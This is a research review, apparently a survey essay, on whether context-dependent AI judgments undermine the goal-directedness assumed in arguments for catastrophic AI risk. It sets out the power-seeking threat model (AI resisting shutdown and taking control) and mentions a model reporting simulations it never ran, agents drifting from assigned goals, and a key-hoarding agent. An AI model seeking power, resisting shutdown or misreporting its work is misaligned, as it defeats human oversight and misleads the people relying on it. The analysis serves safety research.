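# Context-dependent inconsistency and the stable pursuit of goals in AI systems

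## Goals, contexts and the kinds of inconsistency

AI systems often answer the same question differently in different settings. People do this too, yet many still spend decades on one career or cause. Researchers who study the dangers of AI disagree about whether a system with shifting judgments could likewise pursue a single goal across situations. The disagreement matters because a prominent argument that AI could cause a catastrophe concerns a system that competently pursues one goal for a long time.

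Suppose an AI assistant manages the budget of a small charity. The director asks for a memo to the trustees about a £2,000 training course. The assistant writes that the course is worth about £3,000 to the charity and recommends buying it. The next day the treasurer asks about the same course in a chat window, with the same figures, and the assistant values it at £1,200 and advises against it. Only the context has changed, meaning everything in a situation or prompt that surrounds a question without changing the question itself. Over the year, however, the assistant keeps the charity's spending under its £50,000 limit. It drops a supplier that raises its prices and delays purchases when a grant arrives late. The assistant seems to have a goal, meaning an outcome it steers towards by adjusting its actions when circumstances change, even though it seems to have no settled view of what things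 are worth.

Language models, the programs behind most such assistants, do show swings of this kind. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same paired choices in different deployment contexts, their term for the larger task within which a model makes a choice. The contexts were a bare question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video script. At the median, the highest rate at which a model traded money against human life was 1.89 times the lowest.

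### The argument from capable systems to catastrophe

Versions of the argument differ in how finely they divide it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers similar ground under broader headings. Four steps capture what they share:

1. Capability: developers will build AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.
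2. Goal pursuit: these systems will pursue goals.
3. Wrong goal: some of them will pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
4. Power as a means: power helps with almost any goal, so a system with a wrong goal will have reason to gain resources, resist shutdown and take control away from people.

MIRI supports the capability step by pointing to fields where programs have already passed human experts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went in three days from no knowledge of the game to a level above any human player. Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system beat the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, not at everything.

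AI systems are expected to pursue goals partly because customers will pay for systems that finish long projects. MIRI argues, more fundamentally, that solving problems over a long period is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal. Unexpected events keep disrupting plans, so a system that completes a long project has to keep finding new routes to the same end. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the argument for AI x-risk, also raises the possibility that training will produce goal-directed systems that nobody set out to build.

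Small examples of wrong goals are easy to find. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such errors will become catastrophic. He argues that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. MIRI takes the opposite view of what such explanations show, arguing that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values that the test is about.

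The last step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses "final goal" for something an agent values for its own sake and "instrumental goal" for something it values as a means. One agent may want to fetch coffee and another to make paperclips, but neither will succeed if someone has switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012, and Thorstad points out that Bostrom's wording combines the claim that power would make an agent's goals easier to achieve with the claim that agents will therefore pursue power. Money would further many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about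 other people and the law. A catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

People who take the whole argument seriously give very different estimates of the risk. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at above 10 percent. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

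The goal-pursuit step assumes that a system is coherent. The capability step does not require this, because a system could excel at chemistry or persuasion without pursuing any goal. The two later steps also assume coherence, since a system cannot have the wrong goal unless it has a goal, and money it acquires helps with that goal only if it still has the goal when it spends the money. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the catastrophe requires systems that remain "coherent optimizers over a long horizon", and that language models do not begin as optimizers and have to be trained to act like them. Their paper takes up Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's hot-mess thesis, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he first tested with a small survey.

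It is harder to say how much coherence the argument needs. Carlsmith deliberately requires little. His planning systems need not keep the same objectives across circumstances or plan all the time. He requires only that people can predict what such a system does by treating it as using a picture of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives. The charity's assistant might meet that standard despite its memo and its chat.

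### How a language model runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers. During training, an optimization procedure adjusts the weights so that the program predicts a very large body of text more accurately, and further training adjusts them so that it follows instructions and solves problems. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, which may include instructions, documents and the earlier conversation. The program draws one token at random according to its probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Many models write out reasoning text before they answer, which influences the answer.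 Developers turn a model into an agent by placing it in a loop. In Tarsney's description, a user states an objective, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding software carries the plan out and updates it with feedback from the environment. The charity's assistant therefore has the same weights when it writes the memo and when it answers the chat, so its answers can differ only because the text it is given or the random draws differ.

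### Four kinds of inconsistency

Writers on this subject use "incoherent" for several properties that can occur separately, so evidence of one may be only weak evidence of the others.

Cross-sample variation occurs when the same system gives different results on repeated runs of the same input. Suppose the treasurer sends the same message a hundred times, asking whether to buy a laptop or a printer at the same price, and the assistant picks the laptop 52 times and the printer 48 times. Suppose memos produce the same split. All of this variation comes from random sampling. The assistant rates the two purchases about equally, which is a consistent view, and neither the setting nor the length of the task makes any difference. Hägele and colleagues study this kind of inconsistency by holding a model fixed, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question, and calculating how much of the model's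 error comes from variance between runs.

Context dependence is a systematic change in a system's judgment when the context changes but the question does not. It can occur without randomness and without affecting the system's choices. Suppose the assistant always picks the most likely token, so that every run gives the same result, and the price of the training course is cut to £900. The assistant still values the course at £3,000 in every memo and £1,200 in every chat, but it now recommends buying in both because both values exceed the price.

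Preference incoherence means that no single ranking or utility function can reproduce a set of choices. An assistant shows only this kind of inconsistency if it picks the course over the laptop, the laptop over the printer and the printer over the course in every setting and on every run. Context dependence can also cause preference incoherence. At the original price of £2,000, the assistant buys the course after the memo and declines it after the chat, and no single ranking can put buying the course both above and below not buying it. Shifting valuations produce incoherent choices only when the options are close enough in value for the shift to change which one the assistant picks.

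Goal drift is movement away from an assigned goal during one long task. Arike and colleagues (2025) measured it over stretches of more than 100,000 tokens in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. An assistant would show drift without other inconsistency if its developers kept adjusting its weights during the year in response to staff approval ratings. In January it would turn down anything that threatened the £50,000 limit, and by October it would approve whatever the staff liked. On any given day, its answers would still agree across memos, chats and repeated runs, and they would fit a single ranking. An assistant with fixed weights drifts instead because a record of earlier steps builds up in its prompt, so its drift is context dependence spread over a long task. For example, in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to the goal of maximizing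 profit under pressure, but they often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Researchers still have good reason to treat drift separately, because the assigned goal gives them a fixed point from which to measure.

### Transitive preferences and the money pump

Preference incoherence has the most exact theory of the four. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual theory multiplies the utility u(o) of each outcome o by its probability p(o) and adds up the results:

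EU = Σ p(o) × u(o)

An agent that maximizes expected utility weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the largest total. If a laptop has utility 1, the course 0.6 and nothing 0, the agent prefers getting the course for certain to an even chance of the laptop or nothing, because 0.6 exceeds 0.5. Tarsney adopts expected utility theory as an account of how an agent chooses means, and the theory is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

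An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, violate transitivity. No utility function can represent them, because the utility of x would have to be greater than itself.

Philosophers and economists use the money pump to illustrate what is wrong with circular preferences. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with such preferences, that leaves the agent with what it had and less money. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, each by enough to pay £1 for the exchange. It starts with the apple. A trader offers it the plum for the apple and £1, then the pear for the plum and £1, and finally the apple for the pear and £1. The agent accepts each trade. It now has its apple back and is £3 poorer, and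 the trader can start again.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this. It can see that it would accept the last trade, so taking the second would lead back to the apple with less money. It prefers the plum to that, so it makes one trade and stops. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs pumps that work even on agents with foresight. In one, the trader first offers to end the bargaining for £1 and let the agent keep its apple. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer the pear for the apple, and if it refuses that, the plum. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take the plum over the apple, so at the second it would take the pear over the plum. The first offer is then in effect a choice between the pear and the apple minus £1. The agent prefers the apple minus £1, so it pays, although it could have kept the apple for nothing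 by refusing all three offers. It is disputed whether the threat of such losses would push real AI systems towards coherence.

Circular preferences are hard to observe. *Transitivity of preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2011) reconsidered a well-known 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, together with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of individuals violating transitivity was lacking. The difficulty arises partly because random variation between samples of someone's choices can look like incoherent preferences. Someone who is indifferent among three goods and settles each pairwise choice by tossing a coin will produce one of eight equally likely patterns. Two of the eight are cycles, so a single round of choices will look circular a quarter of the time even though the person has no circular preference. Repeated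 trials are needed to distinguish this chance result from a real circular preference.

### Three hard cases

Variation between runs does not, by itself, show that a system lacks a goal. A good poker player varies how they play the same hand. In a simplified version of the game, a player who bets the size of the pot should be bluffing in one bet out of three. An opponent who calls then risks one unit to win two and breaks even on average, so they cannot exploit the player's strategy. A player who bluffed on a fixed schedule would lose money to anyone who worked out the schedule. If a researcher dealt the good player the same hand many times, they would see a great deal of cross-sample variation, all of it serving the one goal of winning money. Standard decision theory allows this. In Tarsney's framework, a strategy may assign probabilities to actions instead of selecting one.

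A model can be consistent without pursuing any goal. A broken model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question never varies its answers between runs or contexts, and the measure that Hägele and colleagues use counts all its errors as consistent. Whether it is consistent also depends on how one describes its output. When offered (A) the course and (B) the laptop, it picks the laptop, but if the labels are swapped, it picks the course. Its choice of letter stays the same while its choice of purchase changes. For this reason, careful studies of model preferences present each pair in both orders.

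The diplomat is harder to classify. She is blunt with her own ministry, warm with the other side and vague with the press, and she may describe the same treaty clause as a triumph to one audience and a minor concession to another. Her aim throughout is to get the treaty signed. Her judgments would look strongly context-dependent to anyone comparing transcripts, but the changes are part of how she pursues that aim. The charity's assistant could be doing something similar. Perhaps it puts a high value on the course in the memo because trustees tend to cut whatever staff request, and gives the treasurer a franker figure. Or perhaps the formal style of a memo brings out a different valuation, and the difference serves no purpose. Both explanations predict the same pair of answers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate a change in a model's preferences from a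 change in what it infers the user expects, so their results do not show which explanation holds for the models they tested.

### Why a utility function can fit almost anything

It may seem that the assistant's contradictory choices at least rule out a single utility function. They do so only if the outcomes are purchases. Suppose that an outcome is a pair consisting of a context and a decision, and assign the numbers as follows:

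| Context | Buy the course | Decline it |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 1 | 0 |
| Chat | 0 | 1 |

The assistant now maximizes utility on both occasions. Its behavior is exactly what it was before, and the incoherence has disappeared from the description.

The same method works for any behavior. Grace (2021), discussing an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, describes a creature that only twitches on the ground. A utility function can assign 1 if the creature does what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world up to that moment, and 0 otherwise. By this standard the creature is an ideal maximizer that wants to make the right twitch at every moment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because a utility function can rate that history above all others.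 So the fact that a system maximizes some utility function is no evidence that it has a goal in any sense that bears on risk.

The money pump faces the same threat. An agent that has paid £3 to recover its apple could claim to value an apple with a trading history over an apple without one. In *Money-Pump Arguments* Gustafsson replies that without some limit on how finely outcomes can be divided, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. In the charity example, this rule would probably treat "course bought after a memo" and "course bought after a chat" as the same outcome, and the contradiction would return. The rule is reasonable for a theory of rationality but less useful for predicting what an unfamiliar AI system will do, because such a system might respond to differences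 that no sensible person would care about.

We still need a way to tell a goal from a record of past behavior. They differ partly in that attributing a goal to a system lets us predict what it will do in new situations. The table above has no row for a phone call, so it doesn't predict what the assistant will do when the director phones about the course. The hypothesis that the assistant steers towards spending under £50,000 does make a prediction, which can turn out to be false. Carlsmith likewise counts a system as a planner if its behavior is close enough to planning that we can successfully predict it on that basis. He includes AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, but not forest fires, balls that roll downhill or robots that twitch at random.

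The other part is adjusting to obstacles. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan at once when an opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does. A thermostat also corrects for disturbances, but within narrow limits. If someone leaves a window open, it runs the heating for hours because it has no model of the room that includes the effect of shutting the window. Carlsmith also leaves thermostats off his list of planners.

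The poker player and the diplomat pass both parts of the test, and the model that always answers "B" fails both. Someone could test the charity's assistant by withholding an expected grant in June, closing the account with the cheapest supplier, and checking whether spending still ends the year under the limit by some route the assistant has not used before. The assistant could pass even if its valuation of the training course kept moving between £1,200 and £3,000. An observer could then predict the year's total with some confidence, but would still need to know whether the question came in a memo or a chat to predict the assistant's recommendation about the course.

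## Cached judgments as a source of context dependence

The charity's assistant may give the training course two different values because each time it reuses an answer, or a rule for producing answers, that it learned from similar cases instead of working out the value from scratch. Psychologists have developed this idea to explain inconsistent human judgments. If the idea is right, judgments should shift with context in regular ways.

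### When a shortcut is worth using

Thinking takes time and effort that a person could spend on something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build this cost into their definition of a good way of thinking. Expected utility theory ranks actions by their results. Lieder and Griffiths rank the mental procedures that lead to actions, which they call heuristics, and subtract what each one costs to run. The best heuristic h is the one that maximizes

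E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

Only heuristics that the brain can run are candidates. A heuristic's cost depends on how long it takes, how much mental capacity it uses and what else the person could have done with that time and capacity. Suppose a careful calculation leads to decisions worth £10 on average and takes £3 worth of time, while a rule of thumb leads to decisions worth £9 and takes 10p worth. The rule of thumb is better, because it nets £8.90 rather than £7. If the decisions were worth a hundred times as much, the calculation would be better, netting £997 rather than £899.90.

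People do not solve this problem afresh for each decision, because that would also take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it in advance. They add that a separate heuristic for every situation would take far too many resources, partly because the brain would have to choose among them. Each heuristic therefore has to serve many situations, and it will suit some better than others. How closely people approach the ideal is unknown, and Lieder and Griffiths offer their framework mainly as a way to build models of thought that experiments can test.

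### Reusing earlier inferences

The simplest shortcut is to store an answer and reuse it. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, give the example of a picture in which most people can make out nothing at first. Once they have found the dalmatian, they see it immediately on every later viewing, so they cannot be repeating the original work. People rarely face exactly the same question twice, but they often face related ones. Amortized inference means answering new questions quickly by reusing what one learned from past ones.

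Gershman and Goodman looked for such reuse in 146 people, who had to guess which officers in an army had defected after the enemy offered bribes. The general defected with probability 0.5. Every other officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if his superior had stayed loyal. Participants answered an easy question about a middle-ranking officer, given what his two subordinates had done, and a harder question about the general. One way to solve the harder question uses the answer to the easy one as a step. Half the participants saw the easy question first. The researchers put each person's answer to the easy question into the formula for the harder one and compared the result with the person's actual answer. The two correlated when the easy question had come first (r = 0.28) but not when it had come later (r = −0.11, not significantly different from zero).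 The correlation of 0.28 is modest, but the researchers found none on a comparison question that offered nothing to reuse. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question relatively faster if they had already seen the easy one.

Reusing earlier judgments makes a new judgment depend on what came before it. Dasgupta and colleagues reported a related effect in *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018). According to a review by Gershman, *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), people's answers to a series of problems depended on the problems they had seen earlier, even though the problems were unrelated. Gershman suggests that the same process may help explain why the order of questions affects answers to opinion surveys.

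### A judge trained on even odds

A more powerful shortcut is to learn a rule that covers every question of a certain kind. Suppose a grant has not reached the charity's account. Either the bank has delayed it or the funder has withheld it, and past records show that 70 percent of late grants are bank delays. This is the prior, the probability before any further evidence. The bank's website then shows a status code that is three times as likely to appear with a delay as with a withheld grant. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

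(0.7 / 0.3) × 3 = 7, or odds of 7 to 1

The probability of a bank delay after the evidence, called the posterior, is therefore 7/8, or 0.875.

Now take a judge who trained only on cases in which delays and withheld grants were equally common. With even prior odds, evidence of 3 to 1 always gives a posterior of 0.75. The judge can ignore the prior and still be right every time, so nothing in training discourages the shortcut. Outside training, the errors follow a pattern:

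| Prior | Correct posterior | Cached answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The judge overestimates when the prior is low and underestimates when it is high. Anyone who knew the judge's training could predict the direction and size of each error.

Engineers train neural networks to make inferences in much the same way. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), a review of the techniques, describes a standard objective. Training adjusts the network's weights φ to minimize

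E_x[ KL( p(z | x) ‖ q_φ(z | x) ) ]

Here x is a question and its evidence, z is the unknown quantity, p(z | x) is the correct posterior and q_φ(z | x) is the network's answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. E_x is an average over questions, weighted by how often each kind comes up in training, so a large error on a rare question adds little to the total.

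Suppose a small network lacks the capacity to take the prior into account, so it has to give one answer whenever the evidence is 3 to 1. In its training, 95 percent of such questions have even priors and 5 percent have a prior of 0.1. The objective is lowest when the network answers with the average of the correct posteriors:

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725

The network is then off by 0.025 on the common question and by 0.475 on the rare one. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) uses the term "amortization gap" for how much worse a shared network does on one case than an approximation fitted to that case alone. A larger network could use the prior and close the gap. Extra capacity would not help the judge who saw only even priors, because that judge's rule already fits its training perfectly. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize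 Bayesian Inference?* (2026) therefore counts errors from a mismatched prior separately from amortization errors.

In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether people learn rules of this kind. According to Gershman's review, some people practiced on problems in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rates, or priors, were not. They learned in effect to ignore base rates, and they made errors on later test problems in which base rates mattered a great deal. Training on informative base rates and weak evidence had the opposite effect, with errors on tests where the evidence was strong. People thus answered the same test problems differently depending on which problems they had practiced on, which would not have happened if they had applied one fixed formula to the numbers they were given.

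### How a cue selects a rule

A system can hold several cached rules, and the context can determine which one it applies. Suppose that in the assistant's training data, 70 percent of the late grants discussed in memos were bank delays, compared with 50 percent in chats. Treating the format as a sign of the base rate would have made the assistant's predictions more accurate. It now puts the chance that the charity's missing grant is merely delayed at 0.875 in a memo and 0.75 in a chat. The format is a legitimate clue until the treasurer states that the base rate is 70 percent. After that, the format adds no information, and the difference between the two answers is a bias. If the assistant pauses purchases whenever the chance of a mere delay falls below 0.8, it will pause them after the chat but not after the memo.

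Small networks do something similar. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three tasks. In one, a network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next color. Depending on the training, its predictions resembled those of one of two Bayesian predictors or a blend of the two. The memorizing predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the urns used in training and uses the draws to infer which one, while the generalizing predictor allows for any mixture of colors.

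Suppose training uses only two urns, one 90 percent red and the other 10 percent red. A new urn then yields six red balls and four blue. The memorizing predictor assigns a 99 percent probability to this being the mostly red urn, and an 89 percent probability to the next ball being red. If the draws had been four red and six blue, its estimate for the next ball would have been 11 percent. The generalizing predictor's estimate would have changed only from 58 percent to 42 percent. A small change in context can therefore produce a large change in judgment when it switches the system from one remembered case to another.

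Wurgaft and colleagues closely predicted the networks' outputs with a formula that has three adjustable parameters and weighs each predictor's accuracy in training against its complexity. The formula resembles the resource-rational objective, but it penalizes a rule's complexity rather than its running time. Engineers have also used the influence of context deliberately. Standard amortized methods fix the prior during training, and *PriorGuide* (2025) notes that changing it has traditionally meant retraining the network. The method in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this by placing example datasets before a question, which supply a different prior without changing the weights.

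The evidence on large language models is less direct, because nobody can list the questions they were trained on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an older result from McCoy and colleagues that fits the account well. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding procedure was the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a more ambiguous case. Two models used base rates about doctors and nurses in their own reasoning, then judged a person who did the same thing to be incompetent and immoral. The models may have learned one response to probability problems and another to questions about the ethics of stereotyping. But estimating a probability and judging a person's character are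 different questions, so this inconsistency is not context dependence in the strict sense.

### Language models with and without written reasoning

When a language model answers immediately, it runs its network once for each token of the answer. Each run, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers however hard the question is. The answer therefore relies heavily on what training has stored in the weights and resembles a cached judgment. Written reasoning adds forward passes and lets later steps build on earlier ones, so the model can complete calculations that do not fit into a single pass. The difference is one of degree, because a single forward pass can do some calculation and written reasoning is itself produced by forward passes.

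If the comparison holds, reasoning should help most on unfamiliar problems that have a known solution method. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with procedurally generated worlds that no model could have seen in training. Each world had eight invented classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior and all the relevant probabilities, chose experiments, saw their results and reported how likely each class was. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments, and they finally gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their answers were nearly exact.

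A harder version of the problem had no exact solution and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had never performed. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal. Extra text improved the answer only when it carried out the required computation.

In logic problems, too, models seem to have used believability as a shortcut for validity. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether conclusions followed from their premises. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognized every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 61 percent of those with an unbelievable one. When it wrote out its reasoning, it recognized 93 percent of the latter. Its overall bias fell from 0.348 to 0.096,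 on a scale where 1 means that believability alone decides the answer, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.213 to 0.014. The models also represented "valid" and "true" in similar ways internally, and pushing a model's internal state towards one changed its judgments of the other.

Other biases have survived reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a feature that should not matter. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and estimates still shifted towards an irrelevant number in the scenario after the longest reasoning observed. The study used only five scenarios for each of six biases, and the reasoning was short, with GPT-5.1 averaging under 120 tokens. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models also tended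 to favor options because of their position in a list. Reasoning made this bias larger in all four and reversed its direction in one.

One possible explanation is that reasoning often starts from the cached answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) found in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the answer a model favored before reasoning skewed both the reasoning it wrote and how it used that reasoning. In a probability problem, a model can correct a bad starting point by applying a known method, but there may be no such method for an open-ended estimate in a management scenario. Some biases may also come from human errors in the training text rather than from limited computation. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists these errors among the sources of language models' biases. Language models learn to predict what people write, and a perfect predictor of such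 text would reproduce its errors however much it computed. The analogy with amortized inference is weakest here, because an inference network trains towards the correct posterior.

Reasoning within one conversation also does little to make a model's answers consistent across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. For example, someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, would pay £1.10 for a pair of tickets that together return £1. When each question was asked in its own chat, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When the questions were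 asked in a single chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, both reasoning models. These models could apply the rules of probability to their earlier answers in the same chat, but they could not see those answers in a new one.

### Errors in estimates and errors in aims

In the resource-rational formula, the utility function u and the heuristic h are separate, so a different heuristic can change every estimate an agent makes without changing its goal. The charity's assistant pauses purchases after the chat and continues them after the memo, but both times it is trying to keep spending under £50,000. Its cached estimates make it worse at this in predictable ways. If it applied Bayes' rule each time, it would get 0.875 in both settings and make the same decision.

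More computation would not correct a mistaken aim. If training had instead given the assistant the aim of pleasing whoever it talks to, better reasoning would help it work out what the director and the treasurer each want to hear, and its valuations of the course might move further apart. Better reasoning would likewise help an assistant that aimed to spend as much as possible find ways to spend more.

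It is unclear whether language models keep estimates and aims apart like this. The same weights produce both, and the assistant's valuation of the course might be a cached response with no further aim behind it. One test would be to have the assistant reason at length in both settings. If its valuations of £1,200 and £3,000 then converged, they were probably rough estimates of the same thing. Models' preferences do tend to become more consistent with reasoning, although Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more from run to run after longer reasoning. If the valuations stayed apart, the result would be harder to interpret, because the assistant might have a different aim in each setting or might have reasoned its way back to its original answer.

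## Stable aims in people whose judgments vary

Those who doubt that capable AI systems will be coherent point out that intelligent people contradict themselves, while their opponents reply that the same people stick to a career or cause for years. Psychologists have measured these contradictions in some detail, and their results offer clues to how people persist despite them.

### Choices that change with the question

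In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between two gambles. The first gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise. The second gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the first gamble but put a higher price on the second. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, explain how a trader could exploit such a preference reversal. Suppose someone would rather have the first gamble but prices it at $3 and the second at $5. The trader sells her the second for $5, gives her the first in exchange for the second, and then buys the first back for $3. She ends up with no gamble and $2 less than she started with.

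Professionals are open to similar effects in their own field. In a study that Arkes and colleagues describe, 27 judges, law professors and other jurists evaluated realistic rape cases in which a DNA match was the evidence against the defendant. Forty-five percent found the defendant guilty when the case gave the accuracy of the DNA analysis as conditional probabilities, compared with 32 percent when it gave the same information as counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source. Much of the gap probably came from misunderstanding, since only 13 percent worked out the correct probability from the conditional probabilities, while 68 percent did so from the counts. The jurists could all have been aiming for a correct verdict and still disagreed because the format changed their estimates.

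### The person-situation debate

Conduct also varies between settings. In 1928 the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published studies of honesty in schoolchildren. According to *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, the correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a child who is more honest than most in one situation has about a 56 percent chance of being more honest than most in another, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

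Other researchers found much the same. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts how Theodore Newcomb recorded the behavior of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s to see which were outgoing. The average correlation was about 0.14, and the result eventually led Newcomb to leave the study of personality. Mischel had reviewed decades of such findings in a 1968 book. Its critics took him to be arguing that personality hardly matters because the correlations seldom exceed 0.30 or at most 0.40, as W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* puts the claim. The resulting dispute lasted into the 1980s.

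Defenders of personality replied that a single act is a poor measure and that researchers should average over many. If any two situations correlate at r, the average over k situations correlates with the average over another k at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.20 and k = 25, the result is 0.86. Later data fit this pattern. *Moral Character* describes a study that followed college students for nine days and asked them repeatedly about their honesty, compassion and fairness. Students' averages in one half of the study correlated with those in the other half at between 0.66 and 0.97, although these were self-reports. But a stable average is not a goal, since one person may tell the truth in 90 percent of situations and another in 60 percent, year after year, without either trying to bring anything about.

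The philosopher John Doris distinguished behaving consistently when the same kind of situation recurs from behaving consistently across different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that he accepted that people do the first, such as when eating at home, but doubted that most people show a virtue like temperance across restaurants, parties and airports. Rachana Kamtekar, one of his critics, replied that consistency should be relative to a person's own values, goals and plans. Someone can look erratic to others while following a pattern that makes sense given those values, goals and plans, as a diplomat does when she describes one treaty clause in two ways.

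### If-then profiles

Mischel came to think that the variation itself contains a pattern. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report the main evidence, which came from another summer camp, one that treated children aged 7 to 13 for behavior problems such as aggression. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child reacted in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time-out.

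The researchers scored each child against the other children in the same situation. This removed effects common to most children, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised, and left what was distinctive about each child. They then divided the occasions into two non-overlapping sets and checked whether a child's profile across situations in one set resembled the profile in the other. If the remaining variation were noise, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less so than the others when another child approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive, relative to the others, in response to these friendly approaches.

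A correlation of 0.47 leaves plenty of room for chance, and the figure for friendly talk is low. Still, the children differed from one another in partly predictable ways, such as "if an adult warns him, then he shouts". A study of 63 college students suggests that such profiles also matter to how people see themselves. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their profiles were more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5. Those of students who considered themselves inconsistent had almost no stability.

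Mischel and Shoda attribute the profiles to a stable network of beliefs, feelings, goals and plans, with different situations activating different parts. The camp data are compatible with this explanation but do not show that a goal lies behind any particular profile. "If it is a memo, then £3,000; if it is a chat, then £1,200" is also an if-then profile, and a program that looked up its answers in a fixed table would have a perfectly stable profile. The camp study establishes that context dependence in people is partly systematic. To find a goal, an observer would still have to see how someone responds to new situations and obstacles.

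### How people keep to long aims

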